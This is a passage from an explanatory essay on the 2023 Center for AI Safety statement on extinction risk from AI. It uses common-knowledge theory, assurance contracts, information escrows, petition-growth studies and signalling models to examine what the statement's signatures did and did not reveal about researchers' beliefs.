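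When the neighbours had watched the crash together, participants were on average 87.7 per cent certain that Edward knew about it, and 72.5 per cent certain of a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know". They also judged a belief with eighteen layers, written as a sentence that nobody could follow. Of those who had read about the shared experience, 63.3 per cent thought this belief was justified, compared with 23.3 per cent of those who had read about the phone call. In a second study with cartoons, the figures were 89.5 per cent for a public event and 17.5 per cent for one that the characters had watched separately. Each study had only about sixty participants, who had nothing to gain or lose, but the results fit Lewis's account well, in that people do not need to work through the levels if they can see that an event is public.

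Between a sixth and a quarter of participants also wrongly credited characters with endless layers of knowledge that they could not have had. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports a similar result from three experiments with 802 participants, who played a two-person game in which the crucial fact could never become common knowledge. After only a few levels of shared knowledge, people acted as though it had, and they lost money when their partner did not do the same.

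Such mistakes could help someone who wants people to speak up. A researcher who wrongly assumes that all her colleagues have seen the statement may speak up when a more careful colleague would not, and then discover that her head of department has never heard of it.

A 2020 study by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott is closer to the organisers' diagnosis, though it does not test common knowledge. The researchers recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, when Saudi custom gave husbands the final say on whether their wives worked. Nearly nine in ten privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had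 learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives.

The men learned what others thought, but not that the others had learned it too. Correcting their beliefs about each other was enough to change some behaviour without a public announcement. But the men did not have to declare anything in front of their neighbours, whereas an AI researcher who speaks about extinction usually has an audience. The study also concerned a view that nearly everyone in the room held. If only a third of researchers had feared extinction from AI, telling them the true figure might have made the worried ones less willing to speak.

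### Does coordination need common knowledge?

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who worked on the butcher-and-baker experiments and the 2026 study, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. In *From Game Theory to Gossip*, Pinker describes the book as being about money, power and everyday life. According to the podcast Mindscape, he also uses the presence or absence of common knowledge to explain much of what people leave unsaid.

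Pinker and his co-authors write that coordination requires common knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman had argued in 2018 that it does not, and that people never have common knowledge anyway. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Alice and Bob are looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. They obviously seem to have common knowledge that the mast is over 100 centimetres, but nobody sees heights exactly. For all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it might look 298 centimetres tall to her. Repeating this step eventually brings the height down to 100 centimetres, so they don't have common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Another philosopher, Daniel Immerman, replied that people often don't consider all the heights in between, in which case the steps don't reach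 100 centimetres.

Lederman's explanation of the electronic mail game is more useful here. He showed that if Lizzi thinks Joanna may well be the sort of person who just drives to B, a few messages are enough for them to meet there. On this view, rational people fail to coordinate in the game only because each is certain that the other is perfectly rational, and nobody is certain of that in real life. If he is right, the organisers of the 2023 statement only had to make enough researchers confident enough about enough of their colleagues, which takes less than the common knowledge they promised. This is consistent with the experiments, which show that a public announcement makes coordination easier but not that it is necessary, since just under half of the bakers at the two intermediate levels took the risk without one.

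### What researchers could take for granted after the launch

The simplest fact the statement could make common knowledge was who had signed it. The names were on a public website and in the newspapers, so by the next day an AI researcher could be fairly sure that most of her colleagues had heard about the statement and would expect her to have heard too.

Making it common knowledge that the signers believed what they had signed was much harder. On Lewis's account, people must draw the same conclusion from the public event and know that the others do, but readers of the 2023 statement drew different conclusions. Some took Altman's signature as a sincere warning and others as marketing. Even a reader who thought him sincere would know that many colleagues did not. Hinton's belief was closer to common knowledge because he was also giving interviews about it. The sentence was also vague, which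 made it even harder to tell what the signers believed.

On the day of the release, researchers could not yet know that speaking was safe, because nobody had seen how colleagues and employers would treat the signers. A list of names can show that people were willing to accept a risk without showing how large it was. OpenAI staff were a partial exception, because Altman's signature protected them and everyone there could assume that their colleagues knew he had signed. A doctoral student whose supervisor had not signed had no such protection.

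Anonymous surveys had already given researchers some idea of what their colleagues thought. In a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The survey was better than the statement for estimating how common such worries were, because the statement's organisers chose whom to approach. In principle, a percentage can also become common knowledge if enough newspapers print it. But because the survey answers were anonymous, a worried student could not tell from them whether anyone in her department shared her worry or would back her up if she spoke. The statement's signers had made their concern public under their own names.

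The famous names may not have been the most useful ones for this purpose. Shortly after the launch, one supporter complained online that the Center was slow to publish new signatures. He said many academics would find it more practical to know who at their own university had signed, since few of them would collaborate with Hinton or Hassabis. Chwe's model supports his point, because Ana needed to know about two people she could count on and to know that they knew about her.

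## Collecting names in private and releasing them together

The organisers of the 2023 statement collected signatures in private, starting with a few eminent experts, and published the whole list of more than 350 names on 30 May. Early signatories therefore did not have to spend weeks as some of the only names on a public statement about extinction.

How risky it felt to sign in the private stage depended on what the organisers told each candidate. They may have shown her the names collected so far, told her only that many people had agreed, or promised to drop the statement unless enough people signed. Neither Roose nor the Center for AI Safety, in its press release, reported what candidates were told or whether there was a minimum number of signatures.

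### Twenty names

Suppose that being one of *n* people on a published list costs each of them 100/n, because critics have only so much scorn to share out. Speaking honestly is worth 5 to each person. Signing pays if

5 ≥ 100/n

which means that *n* must be at least 20.

| Names on the published list | Cost to each signer | Gain or loss to each signer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −95 |
| 5 | 20 | −15 |
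| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | +4 |
| 350 | 0.3 | +4.7 |

Suppose each of a hundred researchers faces these gains and losses. If names go up on a website one at a time and everyone decides whether to sign by looking only at the current list, the first researcher sees that she would lose 95 by signing and stays away. The other 99 do the same, so the list stays empty even though all of them would be glad to be on a full one.

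Now suppose an organiser collects the names in private and promises to publish nothing unless there are at least 20. If fewer than 20 people sign, nobody finds out, so the signers lose nothing. If 20 or more sign, each of them does at least as well as she would have by keeping quiet. So all hundred can sign safely without knowing what the others will do.

A promise to publish only if a minimum number of people sign helps candidates more than a shared release date does. An organiser who promised only to publish every name on the same day might reach that day with five names, and each of the five would lose 15. A candidate who has already seen 30 names doesn't need the promise, but the first of those 30 had no list to see. The organisers of the 2023 statement may have managed without a minimum because they began with people like Hinton, who had less to lose.

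A minimum of 20 names protects only people who would suffer about as much from signing as those in the table. A doctoral student who would suffer four times as much, at 400/n, needs 80 names for the same protection.

### If people look ahead

Researchers can think further ahead than this. Suppose they decide in turn, only the final list matters, and everyone knows that all hundred have the same to gain and lose from signing and reason in the same way. Anyone who sees 19 names will sign, since more people will follow. Anyone who sees 18 can predict this and will sign too, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller number, down to the empty list. The public website then fills up without an organiser's help.

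But the first signer has to be very sure of her colleagues. If *p* is the probability that the other 99 will follow, and otherwise she will be left alone, she should sign only if

4p − 95(1 − p) ≥ 0

This requires *p* to be about 0.96. If she is 90 per cent sure, her expected loss is 5.9. She does even worse if the ridicule starts on the first morning and her colleagues take three months to join her.

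So private collection helps most when researchers don't know how many others share their view, which is what the organisers believed about AI research.

### Assurance contracts

In economics, an *assurance contract* is an agreement to contribute only if enough others do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the idea with a town about to flood. Only a six-foot dike will save the town. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. If everybody helps, each gains 900, but a resident who lets the others do the work gains 950.

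The residents might therefore stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to get a dike for nothing. The mayor can prevent wasted effort by announcing that work will begin only if enough people turn up at the town hall. He can remove the temptation to free ride by requiring everyone to take part, because then a single absentee means no dike. Everyone helping then becomes an equilibrium, a result for which Tabarrok cites a 1989 paper by Bagnoli and Lipman, among others.

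People can free ride on open letters too. A worried researcher who doesn't sign still benefits if 350 colleagues make the subject respectable, and she can start talking about it the following month. The organisers could hardly have required everyone to sign, since one refusal would then have blocked the statement.

Even in the mayor's strictest version, nobody helping is also an equilibrium. If the walk to the town hall is a slight nuisance, a resident who expects to find it empty won't go, and if all the residents expect this, it will be empty. Signing a statement in private also has small drawbacks, such as the time it takes and the awkwardness of asking an employer. The hundred researchers in the example can all sign safely, but if they expect the project to fail, they may not bother.

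Tabarrok's solution was to pay people when the project fails. In a *dominant assurance contract*, an entrepreneur asks a group to agree to buy something that will benefit them all. If fewer than K of them accept, he pays F to each person who did. If at least K accept, each of those pays him S, and everyone in the group gets a benefit worth V, which is more than S. When K is the whole group, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do, because a person who accepts receives F if anyone else refuses and gains V − S if nobody does.

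Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example in which people pay $80 for something worth $100 to them, and cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods. Tabarrok has since tested refund bonuses in the laboratory with Cason and Zubrickas, and his *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that the bonuses work. He invented the mechanism, however, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

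It would be hard to do the same with an open letter. An organiser could pay scientists only if the statement failed, so that nobody on a published list had received any money, but critics could still say that the signatories had been offered money to sign.

### Information escrows

The legal paper *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a closer parallel to the private list, in which people give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions agreed in advance. The paper proposes using one for sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits a complaint about a professor, and the intermediary forwards it only if at least one other person has complained about him. The complaints may arrive years apart, but the authorities receive them together, and no student knows whether hers was the first.

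Ayres and Unkovic gave two reasons why people hesitate to be the first to accuse someone of harassment. They fear retaliation, and they may not be sure that what happened to them qualifies. A researcher who fears extinction from AI may hesitate for similar reasons, because she is afraid that colleagues will mock her and half suspects that they would be right.

An escrow also makes the complaints better evidence. If two students describe the same behaviour and neither knew about the other's complaint, they are unlikely to have copied each other. Organisers who show candidates a list of famous names give up some of this advantage, because people may sign out of deference. A promised minimum number of signatures can reassure candidates without revealing any names. Since we don't know what the Center told its candidates, we can't tell how many signatures were independent judgements.

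Ayres and Unkovic also considered letting each person choose their own condition. Suppose five researchers agree, one after another, to appear on a list of at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 names. After the first four have replied, the organiser still can't publish anything, because no group of them is large enough to satisfy all its members. Once the fifth agrees, the organiser can publish four names, leaving out the researcher who wanted 99. Ayres and Unkovic preferred a single number for everybody, partly because this system would be difficult to explain.

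Collecting names in private might be worth the trouble for an open letter. Suppose ten researchers would each sign only after two others had. If they have to sign in public, nobody will go first. If each can privately tell an organiser "I'll sign if at least two others do", all ten names can appear at once. The method doesn't work for a more cautious group of ten in which the first person needs two others to sign, the second needs three, and so on up to eleven. Each person has only nine others in the group, so the two who need ten and eleven drop out. That leaves too few signers for the next two, and so on until nobody is left.

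Escrows can also lead people to speak out less. Ayres and Unkovic simulated their proposal using guesses about how victims would behave. When 10 per cent of victims would have complained openly without an escrow, introducing one raised the share of harassing professors who were investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. About three-quarters of the deposited complaints were never matched, and requiring three complaints instead of two raised this to 97 per cent. When 70 per cent of victims would have complained openly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations, from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent, because some of those victims instead deposited complaints that were never released. Similarly, a researcher who was about to write a newspaper article on extinction might hold it back for a joint statement that never appears.

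The results of private matching depend heavily on how many people take part. In 2004, 773 people at Yale University privately named their crushes in a matching system, which found 856 mutual matches. Nebraska let opponents in lawsuits submit confidential settlement offers, and 252 offers led to one settlement.

### Trusting the organiser

A private list can leak. If the list in the example leaks with five names on it, each signer loses 15, and if it leaks with only one, that person loses 95. If the list would otherwise grow to a hundred names, the first signer should sign only if the chance of a leak while she is alone on it is below about 4 per cent. She therefore has to be 96 per cent sure that one organiser will keep the list private, which is usually easier than being that sure that 99 colleagues will sign a public list.

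Secrecy is hard to keep, as the Future of Life Institute found when someone shared the pause letter before its embargo ended. The 2023 statement circulated at several AI labs before its release, so some employees probably knew which of their colleagues had signed. Partial secrecy can be risky too. Ayres and Unkovic warned that a professor who learns that an unnamed student has complained may guess who it was and retaliate. They also worried that people might make false complaints just to find out who else had complained. A hostile colleague could similarly offer to sign a statement just to see the list.

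Ayres and Unkovic wanted the intermediary to be legally separate from the university or employer, which might otherwise press it for information. The Center for AI Safety was not part of any AI lab, but it wasn't neutral, because it both wrote the statement and held the names, and it wanted the project to succeed. It would have been tempted to publish even with only twelve signatures.

It could also have dropped the project quietly, which would have been kinder to the twelve, but then nobody else would have known that the statement had failed. Private collection protects signers but also hides failures, so anyone who judges experts' willingness to sign from published statements will probably overestimate it.

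### Names that arrived after the launch

People who signed after 30 May no longer risked being one of only a few names on the list, but the organisers had to establish who they were. After someone completes the online form, the Center for AI Safety tells them that it may check their email address or contact them to confirm their identity.

The supporter who complained that academics couldn't see which colleagues had signed also thought the delay caused by these checks was harming the Center's reputation. Well-known people he persuaded to sign would be annoyed if their names didn't appear, and he had already heard one complaint that the organisation seemed untrustworthy.

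A person helping the Center replied that new names had gone up since the launch and that a team was working on the rest. The Center published only names it considered noteworthy, because it thought this would give the statement more authority and make it more useful for coordination, and deciding who qualified took time. Signers also had to confirm their work email addresses, and some missed the message until the organisers made it more noticeable. Even after that step, a few submissions might be fake and needed another check. The helper promised to publish all noteworthy signatures within days and conceded that the Center perhaps should have hired more people. The supporter answered that volunteers could have done the work and that attention would fall quickly.

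The helper did not say how prominent a signer had to be to be listed. A high bar makes sense if the readers are journalists, who want to know whether important people have signed. But a worried doctoral student may care more whether the postdoc down the corridor has signed, and that name might never appear. The Center divided its signers into AI scientists and other notable figures, and it could have added a longer list, arranged by university, for everyone else.

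The false names on the pause letter, which anyone could sign, show why the Center was careful. When someone on a list says they never signed it, readers have reason to doubt the other names too. False names can also mislead the real signers about how many people will share the scorn. If five of the 20 names on a list are fake, the other 15 people share all of it. Each bears about 6.7 units of scorn for a benefit worth 5, and would have done better not to sign.

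The Future of Life Institute says it puts every published signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed. This system lets an organiser publish an unknown student's name fairly quickly without vouching for it as firmly as for Hinton's.

### How much the first day matters

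The supporter had reason to worry about fading attention. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, tracked 8,326 petitions to the British government between 2009 and 2011. Only 534 reached 500 signatures, the number needed for an official reply. Of those, 230 got there on the day they launched, half of the 534 got there within two days, and only 31 took more than a month. Petitions with more signatures on the first day tended to finish with more in total, even after the researchers allowed for subject and day of the week.

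Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because first-day signatures count towards the total. A popular cause will also attract more people on its first day and every day after. Hale and colleagues suggested that early signers might encourage others, or that news of a petition spreads fastest at the start. They added that the website may have exaggerated the pattern by making the newest and most popular petitions easiest to find.

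The government's next petition site showed the same pattern. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions. Half never got more than one signature. Those that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours, and after a day a petition's fate was "virtually set".

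In their model, a petition with N(t) signatures after *t* hours grows according to

N(t + 1) = N(t)(1 + μr(t))

Here μ measures the appeal of the particular petition, and r(t) measures how well the site as a whole still brings in new people. After ten hours, r(t) had fallen to 0.1 per cent.

Yasseri and colleagues found that successful petitions grew quickly from the first hour, without the slow build-up to critical mass that economists and sociologists have usually assumed and that threshold models often predict. They suggested that signing was so easy, especially on a site that didn't display signers' names, that many people were ready to sign as soon as they heard about a petition. An AI researcher who feared her colleagues' reaction in May 2023 could not sign so easily, so support in her field could still have built up slowly.

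The 350 names on the 2023 statement also aren't directly comparable to a petition's first-day total, because the Center gathered its names before launch, while members of the public signed those petitions afterward. A closer comparison is the experiment by van de Rijt and colleagues, in which extra signatures at launch attracted very few more. A long opening list could still make signers feel safe and get the statement into the newspapers. But if attention to the statement faded nearly as fast as attention to petitions, few people were still looking when names were added a week later.

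## What a signature on a minimal text reveals

Two days after the launch, a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's statement wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. The organisers had made the statement easy to sign so that people who shared that worry could admit it. But this also made it easy for people who didn't share the worry to sign, and readers can't tell from the list who they are.

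### A thousand experts

Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 experts privately believe that AI could well cause human extinction. An organiser sends everyone a mild text, and 60 per cent of these believers sign it. So do 20 per cent of the other 700, because they find little in it to object to. That makes 320 signatures, 56 per cent of them from believers. If the organiser sends a demanding text instead, only 30 per cent of the believers and 2 per cent of the others sign. The list shrinks to 104 names, but 87 per cent of them belong to believers.

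| | Mild text | Demanding text |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who sign | 180 | 90 |
| Others who sign | 140 | 14 |
| Total signatures | 320 | 104 |
| Believers as a share of signers | 56% | 87% |
| Believers as a share of non-signers | 18% | 23% |

The odds that a given signer is a believer are

(believers / others) × (share of believers who sign / share of others who sign)

The odds that a signatory is a believer are 3/7 × 3, or 9 to 7, for the mild text and 3/7 × 15, or 45 to 7, for the demanding text. These odds don't depend on the length of the list. If the organiser could double both signing rates for the demanding text, to 60 and 4 per cent, the list would be twice as long but the odds would stay the same. Easier wording makes a signature weaker evidence of belief only when it raises the signing rate proportionally more among the others than among believers. The mild text doubles the rate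 among believers but multiplies it by ten among the others.

How much a signature reveals depends on what the organiser removed to make the text easier to sign. Dropping the demand for a pause gained the statement at least one signatory who feared extinction, since Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter. Softening "extinction" to "serious harm" would mostly have attracted people who did not fear extinction, so readers would have learned less from each name.

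A worried doctoral student might use either list to find a colleague who would back her up. In the earlier two-player example, she had to be 80 per cent sure of her colleague if she would lose 4 by speaking alone, and 50 per cent sure if she would lose 1. If believers would back her and others would not, a signer of the demanding list meets both thresholds, while a signer of the mild list meets only the second. But the mild list contains twice as many believers, and if she talks to three of its signers, the chance that at least one is a believer is about 92 per cent.

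Readers don't know the signing rates, which makes it harder to estimate the number of believers from the mild list than from the demanding one. If there were only 100 believers, the mild text would still collect 320 signatures as long as 29 per cent of the others signed instead of 20. Believers would then make up only 19 per cent of the list. For the demanding text to collect 104 signatures with so few believers, the rate among the others would have to quadruple, from 2 to about 8 per cent.

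Nobody knows the real rates for the 2023 statement, and some people may have signed only because a friend or an employer had. One participant in an online discussion of the launch thought a survey of the signers' risk estimates would have been more useful than a petition. The Center could have combined the two by privately asking each signer for a probability and publishing only the distribution of answers. This would have shown readers roughly how many signers were believers, without adding a clause to the statement that people might object to.

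### How Schneier read the sentence

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June 2023, Schneier wrote that the press coverage had surprised him. The headlines were about extinction, but he thought AI was a danger like pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking. When he agreed to sign, he had in mind a talk he had given in April about technology becoming too powerful for our systems of governance. He thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and thought he should learn not to sign group statements.

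His reading has some merit. Pandemics and nuclear wars can kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone, so a sentence that places AI beside them can seem to be about catastrophes in general. The organisers stressed the comparison with nuclear war in their headline, and Roose opened his report by describing a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars".

But the sentence is about mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI", and nobody can mitigate a risk that does not exist. A signer could think the risk was tiny without contradicting the statement, because cutting a small risk in half is still mitigating it, as the economist Garett Jones pointed out in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #14*. Schneier went further and denied that AI posed such a risk at all. He was right about the comparison but mistook what the signers were comparing. Mowshowitz, who had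 also signed, thought the word "extinction" left no ambiguity about the outcome.

There is good evidence that Schneier had not changed his position, although a signer whose name appears under alarming headlines has a motive to play down what he meant. He quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" and saw fear of it mainly as a mirror of our society. That September, he argued in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) that deeply divided factions were fighting beneath almost all the public declarations about AI. In the version on his blog, *AI Risks* (2023), he asked readers not to let "apocalyptic prognostications" smother the momentum towards regulation.

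Schneier later endorsed a much blunter text, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. The book's website quotes him calling it "sober but highly readable" and its subject "the very real risks of AI". In the longer version that Penguin prints, he adds that both sceptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments, but he does not say which he is.

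*New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that people were more willing to endorse so blunt a title in public than the post's author had expected. One commenter thought the praise would have been much less effective if the title had been more timid. This argument for a demanding text assumes that endorsers accept the title's claim. But people can recommend a book they disagree with, so Schneier's praise reveals less about his beliefs than the title suggests.

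### Common knowledge of names and of beliefs

Schneier's post didn't change the fact that he had signed, but it gave every reader an example of a signer who rejected the central claim. After 1 June, a careful reader had to allow that any other signer might also reject it, and that other readers were allowing for this too. The signers' beliefs therefore could not be common knowledge by Aumann's definition, although their names still could be.

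Readers could still be fairly confident that many of the signers feared extinction, and expect other readers to be, because one exception among several hundred people barely changes that likelihood. But they could not tell how many exceptions there were. Schneier had a popular blog and was willing to admit a mistake in public, while another signer who disliked the headlines could keep quiet. The absence of a wave of retractions is therefore only weak evidence that most signers meant "extinction" literally.

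The signatures showed that several hundred people would put their names to a sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety claimed more, describing the coalition as "establishing" that risk as one of the world's most important problems.

Even close colleagues could misjudge each other's views on extinction risk. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, LeCun said he thought that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable". Their signatures on the 2023 statement could not have settled the question either, because people could sign it without thinking the probability of extinction was significant.

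### What most signers believed

On the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asked whether the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. Lazar and colleagues argued that, if so, company leaders should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. But they thought most signatories held the milder view that runaway AI was still a way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate.

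They concluded that harms AI was already causing, or would soon make worse, deserved more weight, because people could start reducing them without waiting for a breakthrough. They also concluded that experts should talk less about what to fear and more about what to do, and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems at all. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the feared damage long before a rogue machine could.

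Schneier wrote that he agreed with them about most signatories. He had at least signed the statement himself, but he had no special knowledge of what the others believed, and he did not accept the extinction risk.

A supporter of the statement published a reply within days. He argued that humanity could recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction. He also argued that urgency depended on how long it would take to prepare, and that making AI safe might be the hardest problem people had ever faced. He disputed the claim that signers thought the danger was distant by citing forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. Hassabis expected this within a decade, Hinton within 20 years and Altman in the first half of the century.

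Lazar and colleagues offered no evidence about what most signers believed, and the reply named only three of the most famous. The two sides may have disagreed less than they thought. A machine that arrives in 20 years is arguably "a way off yet", and Altman's forecast would be correct if it arrived in 2049. The choice Lazar and colleagues offered also left out a common position. Someone who expects the danger in 15 years, and thinks preparing will take 15 years, has no need to shut down a data centre today but does need to start preparing now.

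The supporter had a better answer to why the companies didn't stop. If one careful company shuts down, a less careful one takes the lead and the danger grows, so only a coordinated solution would work. This explains how a chief executive could sincerely fear extinction and keep training models. But an insincere executive would behave the same way, so outsiders could not tell the two apart by their actions. The argument also does not explain why a sincere executive would not publicly ask all the companies to stop together.

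### The reasons signers gave

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, fits neither of the descriptions of the signers that Lazar and colleagues offered. He published his reasons in the newspaper Global Times five days after the launch, and the research centre he directs reposted them as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). He accepted that superintelligent machines might one day see people as ants, but he thought the danger from near-term AI was more pressing. He argued that current systems process information without understanding it, so one could threaten human survival with no idea what life and death are, and people might not notice in time. He also worried about autonomous weapons and about AI inflaming hostility between people.

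So at least one signer feared that machines could cause extinction because they were too stupid, which would require no scientific breakthrough. Zeng had also signed the pause letter, and he wanted a global safety committee that included every country. He expected the list to work much as a threshold model predicts. Perhaps only a minority had signed, he wrote, but when a minority steps forward first, the majority eventually joins in. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he told the UN Security Council that there was a risk of extinction in both the short and long term.

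Yudkowsky's fear was nearly the opposite of Zeng's. He expected machines far more capable than people to kill everyone by default. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he said the sentence "sounds true" both to someone with his view and to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Hassabis began with AI's potential to advance science and medicine, then called for the precautionary principle and for building and deploying the technology "with exceptional care". Mowshowitz thought that even the low end of the plausible estimates made mitigation worthwhile. Aaronson, another signer, was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time and put the chance of disaster at about 2 per cent. Another OpenAI employee, who discussed the statement online, put it at 70 per cent. Aaronson still wanted action,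 and in his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book he predicted that readers would probably finish it convinced that governments must immediately become more cautious.

The signers who explained their reasons may not be typical of the several hundred who signed. Still, they show how little a reader could infer from a signature alone. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted thought the statement was as strong as its least worried important signer would allow. If so, the wording fits someone like Hassabis or Aaronson fairly well but greatly understates what Yudkowsky believed. A reader who took it as the signers' average opinion would misjudge both the least and the most worried of them.

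Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter he published the week after the statement's launch, that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed but did not get the argument. He could see from the list who was worried, but to find out why, he would have had to ask them one by one, and Zeng and Yudkowsky would have given him incompatible answers.

### Agreement without shared reasons

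In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept the same conclusion without agreeing on the theory behind it. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because an ecosystem depends on it, and others because it might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling who is right. Judges often agree on who should win a case but not on why. Sunstein argued that leaving deep questions alone saves time and lets people who disagree about fundamentals treat each other with respect.

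On this view, there was nothing wrong with Zeng and Yudkowsky signing the same sentence. If the organisers had required a shared account of how AI would kill people, the two would have needed separate statements.

Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree on a particular decision but disagree about principles. The statement's signers were closer to the reverse, since they agreed on a general priority and left every particular open. Sunstein recognised this kind of agreement too. People can endorse equality in a constitution and disagree about what it requires, but they have to argue about it again when somebody must decide actual cases.

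Several hundred signatures give more support to taking the danger from AI seriously than to any particular account of it. Similarly, three doctors might agree that a patient belongs in hospital, one because of his heart, one because of his lungs and one because of his liver. Their agreement is useful because a hospital can examine all three organs, but it is much weaker evidence about any one of them, especially if each doctor thinks the other two are mistaken.

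Sunstein's defence does not cover Schneier, who rejected the conclusion itself.

### When moderates turn out

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann had a different reason to value a broad coalition. In a 1994 article, she studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which helped bring down the East German government in 1989. In her model, people learn how bad a regime is partly from the size of the protests against it and partly from who takes part. Moderate protesters reveal more than committed opponents, who would march whatever the government did, because moderates march only if their own experience of the regime is bad enough. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, too many for onlookers to assume they were all committed opponents.

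Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI researchers have seen alarming evidence. A lifelong campaigner would sign a warning whether or not they had, so his signature doesn't change the estimate. A moderate researcher would sign a demanding text with probability 0.4 if she had seen alarming evidence and 0.1 if she hadn't, so her signature raises the estimate to 80 per cent. If the probabilities for an easier text are 0.9 and 0.6, her signature on it raises the estimate only to 60 per cent.

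Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years, so readers could learn little about the state of the evidence from his signature. Hinton had spent decades building neural networks and had thought the danger was far off, which made him something like the moderate in Lohmann's model. That model supports the organisers' interest in people like him, and in professors who had never campaigned about anything.

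The 2023 statement's design had a weakness, because making it safer to sign could attract more moderates but also meant that each signature revealed less. The marchers in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 had good reason to fear that the police would shoot, so a moderate who marched anyway must have been very dissatisfied. Keeping the word "extinction" in the statement left some risk in signing it, so a signature still conveyed some information.

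### A priority without a policy

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on launch day that the sentence didn't propose a remedy or specify who should carry one out. Critics thought this demanded too little of the signers. Mowshowitz quoted one of them, Denver Riggleman, who asked whether the chief executives were going to stop development or wait for legislation, and answered, "I think not."

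The word "priority" commits the signers to very little. Prioritizing one thing normally means giving something else less money or attention, but the signers did not say what should get less. Schneier's misreading gave the sentence more practical content than most signers did. On his reading, governments should spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, and anyone can compare the budgets to see whether they do.

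The law professor Ryan Calo made a related complaint. He argued that addressing AI's effects on jobs, privacy or the environment would be expensive for companies, while protecting people against a machine that somehow "wakes up" would hardly change their business. Mowshowitz replied that he would love it if preventing extinction were so cheap. He was probably right that it would be expensive, but signing a sentence about it cost the companies nothing, so his reply does not refute Calo's suspicion.

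Defenders of the statement can answer that its purpose was to make a subject discussable, and that people have to agree there is a problem before they can argue usefully about remedies. Naming a remedy would also have reduced the number of signatures. This is a fair defence of a first step, but it doesn't make the signatures evidence of commitment, because a person who accepts a policy that demands sacrifices reveals more about how seriously she takes the danger than one who accepts no policy. Hinton and Bengio later gave that kind of evidence when they signed a 2025 statement that named a policy, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported.

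Altman could call for regulation, object to the European Union's planned AI rules, and still sign the sentence in May 2023, because it committed him to no particular rule. DW reported that he had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU rules, which he said went too far, and had then partly withdrawn the threat.

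## Whether the statement set off a cascade

The Center for AI Safety collected more than 350 signatures before it published the statement, so we can't tell from the launch-day list whether some people's signatures led others to sign. The organisers also hoped that after the launch, worried researchers would see the names and start to speak out.

### What a cascade would have looked like

If publishing the names set off a cascade, researchers who had never said publicly that they feared extinction from AI would have begun to say so soon after 30 May 2023. This would have been more common in workplaces where colleagues had signed, because a colleague's signature makes speaking up feel safer than a stranger's does. Anonymous surveys would have found about as much worry as before, since people in a cascade reveal beliefs they already hold.

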